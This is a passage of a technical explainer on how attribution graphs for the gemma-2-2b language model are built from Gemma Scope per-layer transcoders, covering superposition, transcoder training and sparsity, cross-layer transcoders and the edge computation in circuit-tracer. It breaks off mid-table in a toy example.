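# Attribution graphs for gemma-2-2b built from per-layer transcoders

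## Gemma-2-2b and the idea of an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one next-token prediction. Links run from the words of the prompt, through intermediate units that people can often interpret, to the candidate next words, and each link has a number showing the strength of its effect. The graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, research that aims to explain a neural network's internal computations in terms people can understand. Anthropic published the method in March 2025. Two months later, an open-source library called circuit-tracer and a public website, Neuronpedia, made it available for gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model whose weights anyone can download.

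### The model

Gemma-2-2b is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the model family, gives a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and about 2.6 billion parameters, 590 million of which are used only to represent that vocabulary. Google trained the model on 2 trillion tokens by distillation, in which the small model learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to every candidate token at each step. Those probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next in the text.

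Inside the model, each token of the prompt starts as a list of 2304 numbers from a lookup table. That list is the beginning of the token's residual stream, the running vector on which everything else operates. The stream passes through 26 layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens: eight attention heads each work out how much weight to give every position so far, and carry information over accordingly. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a feed-forward block that processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

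$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. (Gemma also rescales the vector on its way into and out of each part, which these formulas leave out.) Since the layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the sum of all earlier contributions. Attribution rests on this. If a component in layer 20 reads a sum, it makes sense to ask how much of what it read came from layer 4.

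After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the same embedding table it used for the input tokens. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Gemma smoothly limits the logits to between −30 and 30, then converts them into probabilities, so a token with a higher logit is more likely.

### Neurons, superposition and features

Much of the difficulty in interpreting such a model comes from its MLPs. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. Noting what each neuron responds to usually doesn't explain much in a language model, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several concepts with no evident connection. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also point out, in their paper on the *circuit-tracer*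 library, that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really active.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. One of these networks had to compress five input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each property was usually zero, the network represented more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles. This overlap causes interference, because activity in one direction looks like faint activity in another, but properties that are rarely active are rarely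 active together, so the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from toy networks to real ones.

The case against using neurons as units has since weakened somewhat. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for separating mixed concepts, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. Polysemantic neurons are still a good reason to look for better units, but raw neurons remain a viable alternative.

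The units in gemma-2-2b's graphs come from transcoders. A transcoder is a second, wider network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input while keeping almost all of its own units at zero on any given token. Each of these units is called a feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues took the word partly from the "feature detectors" of neuroscience in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the method; some other authors prefer "latent". Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for a property the network itself represents, whereas a transcoder feature is an attempt to capture such a property from outside the network, and that attempt can fail.

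Interpretable features are often easy to name. Dunefsky and colleagues listed the vocabulary tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature in GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European and mainly Polish surnames. Other features are easier to recognise by their effect on the output. In an example from gemma-2-2b in Lin (2025), *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the tokens that feature 5943 of layer 21 promotes most are all names of cities.

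### One graph in words

The correct continuation of the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". Producing it seems to require two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to introduce attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* has a graph of the same prompt for gemma-2-2b, built from per-layer transcoders. Each of the model's 26 MLPs has its own transcoder, whose features write only to that MLP's output.

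Gemma splits the prompt into eleven tokens, including a marker for the start of the text. In the graph, the tokens form a row along the bottom, with the layers stacked above them and the logit for "Austin" at the top right. Above "Dallas" are six features, ranging from layer 4 to layer 20, that Hanna and colleagues labelled "Texas". Above "capital" are five features that they labelled "capital". Attention carries information from these columns to the last one, above "is", where other features, including feature 5943 of layer 21, promote the names of capital cities. The final links run from this column to "Austin". The graph suggests the chain Dallas, Texas, Austin. Experiments that change the Texas features and measure the effect on the answer can test whether the model depends on the middle step.

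A graph of this kind has four types of node:

- A token node is the initial vector of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node is one transcoder feature that is active at one position.
- An error node is the part of one MLP's output, at one layer and position, that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
- A logit node is the score of one likely next token.

Each edge represents the direct effect, positive or negative, of one node on another. To make these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. A graph therefore shows what information attention moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the attention heads attended to "Dallas".

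An attribution graph covers only one prompt. In a joint post, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations compare attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Because the graph describes a model whose MLPs have been replaced with transcoders, Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors treat what they find in it as a hypothesis about the original model.

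### Where the method came from

Before transcoders, researchers who wanted interpretable units mostly used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a set of activations from a few active features. These are good at finding concepts but much worse at explaining how one concept leads to another, because at least one MLP, with a separate nonlinearity in every neuron, usually sits between an early feature and a late one. Dunefsky and colleagues got around this in 2024 by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. They picked a feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the search from each of those, working back towards the input. The idea of a transcoder was not new, as they acknowledge,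 but nobody had explored it properly. The largest model they studied had 1.4 billion parameters.

Anthropic's two papers followed on 27 March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues. They added cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLPs of their own layer and all later ones; a procedure for pruning graphs to a readable size; an interactive interface; and tests in which they perturbed features and checked the consequences. They developed the method on an 18-layer model, and the companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases come from these successes.

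Outsiders could not repeat these results on Haiku because Anthropic does not release its weights. The release of 29 May 2025 gave them a model they could work on. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version under Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges. At launch, the tools supported gemma-2-2b and Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-1b, and used only per-layer transcoders. Support for cross-layer transcoders came later. By 13 June, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the site, according to Lin.

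Other groups were doing similar work at the time. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library, and the company Goodfire implemented the method internally and applied it to GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues published the circuit-tracer paper in November 2025. By then, the library could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Why a model this small

Computing an attribution graph requires recording every layer's activations and running backward passes through the network, and testing one requires changing values in the middle of a computation. A chat interface doesn't allow any of this, so the model must have open weights. The method also needs transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train. Google DeepMind had already trained and published transcoders for every layer of gemma-2-2b in a project called Gemma Scope. To start, a circuit-tracer user only has to name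 the model and the transcoder set.

Gemma-2-2b can also run on the free T4 graphics card in Google Colab, a service for running Python in the browser. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, but the library saves memory by keeping a large part of their weights on disk until it needs them. The card's 15 GB of memory is then enough to compute graphs, display them and run interventions. In the November 2025 paper, gemma-2-2b was the only model that Hanna and colleagues offered on Colab. Neuronpedia is even easier to use, since users only type a prompt and wait a few seconds.

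Gemma-2-2b is convenient to study, but it is a weak model. In 2024 it scored 24.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The smallest model in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, solves 37.5% of the problems in AIME 2026, a competition for strong high-school students, when it writes out its reasoning first. Even Google's newer open models trail the best models. In a ranking of 19 June 2026 based on blind comparisons by human raters, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 placed 43rd, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 placed first. Gemma-2-2b is weaker still, and the contributors to the joint post concede that the behaviours and mechanisms they find in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

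Neuronpedia added graphs for the newer Gemma 3 family in early 2026, but researchers still use gemma-2-2b as a test bed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) tests an automatic method for grouping and labelling features on 15 gemma-2-2b graphs from Hanna and colleagues.

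## The transcoders that stand in for Gemma's MLPs

Every feature node in a gemma-2-2b graph belongs to one of 26 transcoders. If none of their features represents a concept, the graph has no node for that concept, even if the model depends on it heavily.

### Inside one transcoder

A transcoder, like an MLP, processes one token position at a time. Its input is the vector $x$ of 2304 numbers that the MLP receives. Each of its 16,384 features has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of the same length as $x$. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes to the output.

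For each feature, the transcoder takes the dot product of $x$ with the encoder vector, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and adds a bias. The result is the feature's pre-activation. A function called JumpReLU then sets the pre-activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.3 becomes 0, while 0.8 stays 0.8. An ordinary ReLU, which cuts off only negative values, would have let the 0.3 through. Each feature learns its own threshold during training. In symbols, the activations are

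$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors. Since almost all entries of $f(x)$ are zero, the prediction is a fixed bias vector plus a small number of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

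Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained the transcoders that the gemma-2-2b tools use. Their loss for a single input, with $y$ as the true MLP output, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| y - \hat{y}(x) \right\|_2^2 + \lambda \left\| f(x) \right\|_0.$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second counts the active features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the error may rise in exchange for using one fewer feature. Dunefsky and colleagues had used a plain ReLU and penalised the sum of the activations, which also reduces the activations of features that should be strongly active. Counting avoids this but makes training harder. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes neither the count nor the output, so the threshold's gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used a straight-through estimator,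 which substitutes an approximate gradient based on pre-activations very close to the threshold.

This loss does not reward features for being interpretable. Researchers expect that if a network has many features but can use only a few at a time, each feature will tend to represent a single concept. They have to check after training whether this has happened.

### Bridging the nonlinearity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same encoder, threshold and decoder as a transcoder, but its target is its own input.

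This matters as soon as one tries to link two features. Suppose one SAE decomposes the input to an MLP and another decomposes its output. Write $z$ for the activation of a feature before the MLP, $z'$ for that of a feature after it, and $y$ for the MLP's output. A standard estimate of the effect of the first feature on the second is activation times gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

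The last factor runs through the MLP's neurons, so it changes with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature causes some later feature to fire, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the later feature doesn't fire on some other prompts with Polish surnames.

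With transcoders, the link between feature $i$ in layer $l$ and feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token, is

$$z^{(l,i)}\left(d^{(l,i)} \cdot e^{(l',i')}\right)$$

where $d$ is a decoder vector and $e$ an encoder vector. The dot product is the part that depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, the later feature's pre-activation rises by 1.5. The MLP's nonlinearity hasn't gone away, but all of it is now in the features' thresholds, and the route from one feature to the next is linear.

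Before each MLP, Gemma divides the residual stream by its root mean square, so the same pair of features can have a stronger link on one prompt than on another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore hold the divisors and the attention patterns constant, which makes the links exactly linear for any one prompt. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which describes a later suite for Gemma 3, gives the same reason for using transcoders.

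The drawback is that a transcoder could predict the MLP's output correctly without computing it the way the MLP does. Its features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features, though. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M, a small open research model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to favor either with samples of 50.

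### The Gemma Scope transcoders

Gemma Scope is mainly a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues say that training for the whole project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. They also trained one suite of transcoders, for gemma-2-2b only. At this width, each layer's transcoder was trained on 4 billion tokens of the same kind of text as the first Gemma models' pretraining data.

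Two properties of the training data affect the graphs. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special marker that opens each text, so the transcoders were not trained on the first token of a prompt like the Dallas one. The text was also mostly English. Of the text types tested, the Gemma Scope SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The transcoders were trained on the same text and probably share this weakness, although Lieberum and colleagues ran the comparison only on SAEs.

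#### Where they read and write

Gemma 2 normalises the vector before and after each MLP, so "the MLP's input" and "the MLP's output" could each mean the vector before or after normalisation. The normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each of its 2304 entries by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues moved the input gains into the MLP's weights, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and trained the transcoders on the vector just after the division. That vector always has length $\sqrt{2304} = 48$, so a feature responds to the direction of the residual stream but not to its overall size.

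The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* mentions "some discussion" about the output target and specifies that the transcoder predicts the vector after the second RMSNorm, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The transcoder therefore replaces both the MLP and the output normalisation. If it predicted the vector before the second RMSNorm, each feature's contribution would go through one more prompt-dependent rescaling before reaching the stream.

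The circuit-tracer configuration matches this. candle-mi, a Rust interpretability library, includes a copy of the configuration in its source code. The configuration's input point is the normalised vector before the MLP ("ln2.hook_normalized"), and its output point is the MLP's final output ("hook_mlp_out").

#### How sparse they are

Lieberum and colleagues trained several transcoders per layer with different values of $\lambda$. For layer 6, for example, Google published versions with an L0 (the average number of features active per token) of 95, 176 and 329. The header of the configuration file in candle-mi is "lowest L0", meaning that circuit-tracer loads the sparsest version for every layer. Neuronpedia uses these versions too. A Hugging Face user, sjgerstner, in *Variation of average L0 across layers*, listed their values:

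| Layers | L0 of each layer's transcoder, in order |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 76, 65, 49, 54, 88, 87, 95, 70, 52, 72, 88 |
| 11–22 | 5, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 12, 13, 12, 11, 13, 15 |
| 23–25 | 25, 37, 41 |

Across all layers, about 1,020 features are active on an average token, or roughly one in 420. About 78% of them are in the first eleven layers. L0 falls from 88 at layer 10 to 5 at layer 11.

The cause of this drop is unclear. When sjgerstner asked whether the layers had different sparsity targets, srikanta-221 said they did not, and attributed the drop to the geometry of deeper layers combined with adjustments to the range of $\lambda$ values that the report supposedly documents. Asked for the passage, srikanta-221 quoted a sentence about sparsity settings after layer 12 and conceded that the answer was an interpretation. In the Gemma Scope paper, that sentence describes a separate set of SAEs on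 the residual stream, not transcoders. A gemma-2-2b graph with many features in the early layers and few in the middle therefore doesn't show that the model does most of its work early, since at least part of that pattern could come from how Google trained and released the transcoders.

The middle layers may also be too sparse. In the joint post from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of getting a small graph, training sparser transcoders and pruning harder afterwards. Combining them worked best, with a training L0 about 5 to 10 times the L0 wanted after pruning. The Gemma transcoder at layer 11 has only five active features per token, which leaves very little to prune. The best ratio for Gemma could be different, however, because the experiments used GPT-2.

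#### How well they reconstruct

To measure quality, Lieberum and colleagues replaced one MLP at a time with its transcoder and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They plotted the results for layers throughout gemma-2-2b but did not tabulate them. At the same L0, the transcoders worsened predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLP's output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT2-small, even though an SAE has the easier task of reproducing the vector it receives. Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing among them. Transcoders may work less well in larger models or with Gemma's gated MLPs, in which neurons multiply two signals. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. Other training details may favour SAEs, or one of the two groups may have had a bug.

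Replacing one MLP is also a lenient test. Lieberum and colleagues point out that each MLP's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in it may do little harm. An attribution graph uses all 26 transcoders at once, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can compound from layer to layer.

#### Using them on the instruction-tuned model

Google trained the transcoders on the base version of gemma-2-2b, which continues text. Many users are more interested in gemma-2-2b-it, which was trained further to follow instructions. A demonstration notebook in Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library applies the base transcoders to gemma-2-2b-it.

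The evidence that this is sound comes from SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues had the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model write answers to prompts, then inserted SAEs into it. SAEs trained on the base model increased the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model. The base SAEs were further behind on a stricter measure, the share of variance left unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. They trained no SAEs on the instruction-tuned 2B model to compare against, but found that the base SAEs still reconstructed its activations well.

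They ran no such test on transcoders, and success with SAEs doesn't guarantee that transcoders will also transfer. An SAE only has to cope with somewhat different activations, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP, and instruction tuning can change that MLP's weights. If the tuned MLP responds differently to the same input, a base transcoder will still predict the old response. Graphs of gemma-2-2b-it therefore call for more caution than graphs of the base model, especially for chat behaviour such as refusals.

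### Features, neurons and weights

Each MLP in gemma-2-2b has 9,216 neurons, and its transcoder has 1.8 times as many features. The transcoder is about 7 times as wide as its input vector, which is modest, since Hanna and colleagues note that feature dictionaries are often 32 or more times as wide. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also reports that many transcoder features closely match a single MLP neuron, so not every feature is a new unit.

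A transcoder's encoder and decoder matrices each have 16,384 × 2304 entries, about 37.7 million. Across 26 layers, they total 1.96 billion weights, slightly more than the MLPs themselves have.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is much larger, because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues write the predicted MLP output of layer $\ell$ as a sum over all the layers up to it:

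$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. In a 26-layer model, features in the first layer need 26 decoders, those in the second need 25, and so on down to one, which makes 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 decoder matrices. With the same 16,384 features per layer, decoders and encoders together have about 14 billion weights. At two bytes per weight that is 28 gigabytes, against 4 for the per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

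| | Units per layer | Units in total | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own MLPs | 9,216 neurons | 239,616 | 1.7 billion |
| Gemma Scope PLTs | 16,384 features | 425,984 | 2.0 billion |
| CLT of equal width | 16,384 features | 425,984 | 14 billion |

### Chains of near-duplicates

The extra decoders address a structural problem in the per-layer design. Suppose layer 7 produces a signal that the prompt concerns Texas, and the MLPs in layers 14, 16 and 19 each strengthen it. Because each per-layer transcoder must reconstruct its own MLP's output separately, the graph will contain a Texas feature in each of the four layers, with links from one to the next. Ameisen and colleagues call this an amplification chain. A CLT can represent the same process with a single layer-7 feature that writes to all four layers.

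The Dallas graph looks like a case of this. Hanna and colleagues' "Texas" features are in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, and their "capital" features are in layers 1, 3, 4, 6 and 15. The labels don't show whether each later feature adds anything new or only repeats an earlier one. A reader has to compare the features one by one, or group them and lose any differences between them. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) say in *CLT-Forge* that such repetition is part of why graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

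Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect by building paired graphs for their 18-layer model, one with PLTs and one with a CLT. The average path length was 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with CLTs. In one PLT example, a chain about Copenhagen took seven steps.

Shorter paths are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If Gemma's layers pass a concept along and amplify it in stages, the PLT chain follows the computation more literally, while the CLT hides the intermediate stages inside one feature. A stronger argument for CLTs is how much of the computation their graphs capture. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better on this measure than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though they called PLTs "not dramatically worse".

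The same group looked for ways to get the benefit with fewer resources. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an extra linear path from input to output, which has no sparsity penalty and could in principle carry earlier features forward. On GPT-2, it reduced reconstruction error but didn't produce better graphs, perhaps because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. Another design reduced the number of weights by sharing decoders among the features that write to a given layer. It did about as well as PLTs of equal size, and matched CLTs only when a skip path was added.

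CLTs are also harder to train because they need the activations of every layer at once, whereas PLTs can be trained one layer at a time. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They used only 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number used for each Gemma Scope transcoder, and the stored activations would still have taken about 20 terabytes without compression.

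Hanna and colleagues released two CLTs for gemma-2-2b later in 2025. One has 426,000 features in total, the same number as the Gemma Scope PLTs. The other has 2.5 million, or about 98,000 per layer according to Hanna and Piotrowski's Neuronpedia page, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*. With a full set of decoders, the larger CLT comes to roughly 85 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as gemma-2-2b has.

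The 426,000-feature CLT differs from the PLTs in more than its decoders. It uses a plain ReLU where the PLTs use JumpReLU. According to candle-mi's documentation, the CLTs also read the residual stream before normalisation, so their features, unlike those of the PLTs, have access to its size. If the CLT and PLT graphs for a gemma-2-2b prompt differ, any of these differences could be responsible.

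## How the graph for one prompt is computed

A transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, while an attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt, how strongly, and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. To compute these values, circuit-tracer runs the model once normally, builds a simplified copy of that run, and sends a backward pass through the copy from each logit and feature in the graph.

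Ameisen and colleagues designed the algorithm for cross-layer transcoders, and it is a little simpler with per-layer ones.

### The local replacement model

Swapping all 26 MLPs for transcoders produces a model that can be studied directly, but it often gives a different answer from the original because the transcoders' errors compound. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this on their 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases didn't raise the score.

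They therefore correct the transcoders' errors separately for each prompt, and call the result a local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* draws the same distinction: a full replacement model uses the transcoders' reconstructions as they are, while a local one adjusts them to preserve the original MLP outputs. For gemma-2-2b, the construction takes four steps:

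1. Run the model on the prompt and record every MLP's input and output, every attention pattern and every normalisation factor.
2. Feed each recorded MLP input to that layer's transcoder, and record which features are active and how strongly.
3. Subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output. The difference is an error vector of 2304 numbers, one vector for each layer and token position.
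4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the error vector, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

Each transcoder receives the MLP input from the original run, so an error in layer 3 doesn't affect the input to layer 4. The Dallas prompt has eleven tokens, so its graph has 26 × 11 = 286 error vectors, one per layer at each token, and roughly 11,000 active features, based on the average of about 1,020 per token.

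The local replacement model reproduces all of Gemma's activations and logits exactly on the prompt it was built for. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are good. Even a transcoder with no active features would produce it, because the error vector would contain the whole MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. If one word of the prompt changes, the recorded errors and attention patterns no longer apply.

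### Making the effects linear

Transcoders take care of the MLPs' nonlinearity. Attention and normalisation are also nonlinear, and freezing deals with both.

An attention head works in two separable steps. It first computes a score for each position up to and including the current one, by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and that position's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix and adds the results to the current position, in proportion to the weights. Researchers call the first step the QK circuit (query and key) and the second the OV circuit (output and value). Once the attention weights are frozen, only the OV circuit remains, and it only multiplies vectors by constants and matrices.

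Normalisation is simpler: with its divisor frozen, it only multiplies the vector by a constant.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced features through attention heads with the attention scores held fixed, but they kept the heads as separate nodes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also from 2024, inserted SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small to make the OV and MLP parts of its computation strictly linear. Unlike both, Ameisen and colleagues include error nodes and sum over all the heads that connect two features.

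The features' thresholds are still nonlinear, so the algorithm explains each feature's pre-activation and not its activation.

### Choosing what to explain

The graph's endpoints are logit nodes for the most likely next tokens. By default, Hanna and colleagues use the top ten tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability. For example, if one token has a probability of 97%, the graph has a single logit node.

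The next token is less predictable for the Dallas question. On a close variant, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", gemma-2-2b gives "Austin" a probability of 44.1%. The next four tokens, "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort", get between 7.7% and 3.6% each. These five add up to 65%, and none of the next five can exceed 3.6%, so the top ten can't reach 95% and the default rule keeps all ten.

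For each chosen token, the target is its unembedding vector, the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the token's logit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen-3 models that uses circuit-tracer, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) first subtract the average unembedding vector. This removes contributions from features that raise every logit equally, which don't change the probabilities under an ordinary softmax.

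Gemma caps each logit $z$ with the function $30\tanh(z/30)$. The procedure that Hanna and Ameisen describe starts from the final residual stream, before the cap, so when applied to Gemma it explains the uncapped logit. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, but it shrinks large effects. For example, raising $z$ from 20 to 21 raises the capped logit only from 17.5 to 18.1. Gemma also caps its attention scores, but this doesn't affect the graph because the frozen attention patterns already include it.

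The library lets users pick other targets, including functions of several logits, such as the "Austin" logit minus the "Texas" logit. A feature that promotes both tokens equally then contributes nothing to the target, so the graph shows what favoured one token over the other.

### Computing the edges

Let $s$ be a source feature and $t$ a target feature in a later layer, at the same token or a later one. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

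$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} \, J_{s \to t} \; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on the prompt, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The new ingredient is $J_{s \to t}$, the frozen Jacobian. It is a 2304 × 2304 matrix that describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's layer and position would alter the input of the target's MLP, if attention and normalisation stayed fixed and no MLP in between reacted.

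When both features are at the same token and no attention head connects them, $J$ is a constant from the normalisation, and the formula reduces to the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. A signal between different tokens has to pass through at least one head. Suppose the source has an activation of 3, the head gives the source's token a weight of 0.4, and the source's decoder vector, once transformed by the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 2 with the target's encoder vector. The edge through that head is 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4.

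There are usually many such routes. Ameisen and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over all of them:

$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i^{(p)}$$

Each step $\pi_i$ of a path $p$ either stays in the residual stream, in which case it is the identity matrix, or goes through a head, in which case it is that head's attention weight times its OV matrix. In Gemma, the frozen normalisation factors also multiply these steps. For example, there are seventeen attention layers of eight heads between the "Texas" feature in layer 4 at "Dallas" and the city-name feature in layer 21 at "is", the token after "Dallas". This gives 136 paths through exactly one head and 17,408 through exactly two, counting separately the cases where the first or the second head moves the signal to "is". The edge is the sum over paths of all lengths.

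A backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, sums these paths without listing them. For a target feature, circuit-tracer places the encoder vector $e_t$ at the MLP input where the feature reads and propagates it backwards through the frozen model. At each earlier layer and position, this yields a vector showing how much the target's pre-activation would change per unit added there. The edge from a node is the dot product of this vector with the vector the node added at that location. A feature node adds its activation times its decoder vector, a token node adds its embedding, and an error node adds its error vector. One backward pass therefore gives all the edges into one target.

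The backward pass stops at every feature activation and MLP output, so the edge from $s$ to $t$ includes only the direct effect of $s$ on $t$. Effects that pass through other features appear as chains of edges.

Hanna and colleagues note that earlier circuit-finding methods also used gradients, but only to approximate the effect of removing a component. Here the gradient gives the direct effect exactly, because the function is linear. This holds only within the local replacement model, where attention and normalisation are frozen.

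### Why the edges add up

Every frozen operation is linear, so a feature's input splits into the same parts as the residual stream it reads: the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier MLPs and attention heads. Each attention output is itself a weighted sum of transformed residual streams from the layer before, which split in the same way. Continuing back to the bottom of the model leaves only embeddings and MLP outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of active features' decoder vectors, a bias and an error vector. The pre-activation of target $t$ is therefore

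$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + \beta_t$$

where $\beta_t$ collects the biases.

Ameisen and colleagues leave out $\beta_t$ and give the pre-activation as the sum of the incoming edges. Their equations for the CLT have no bias terms. The Gemma Scope transcoders have an encoder bias for each feature and a decoder bias for each layer, and none of the four node types includes either. Hanna and Ameisen define the error as the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's full prediction, which already includes the decoder bias, so the error nodes don't absorb it. On these definitions, the sum of the edges into a Gemma feature differs from its pre-activation by a bias term.

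For an active feature, the activation equals the pre-activation, so the edges and the bias term add up to that too.

### A toy graph

This example graph has five nodes: one token node E, two feature nodes F1 and F2, one error node X and one logit node L. All biases are zero.

| From | To F1 | To F2 | To L |
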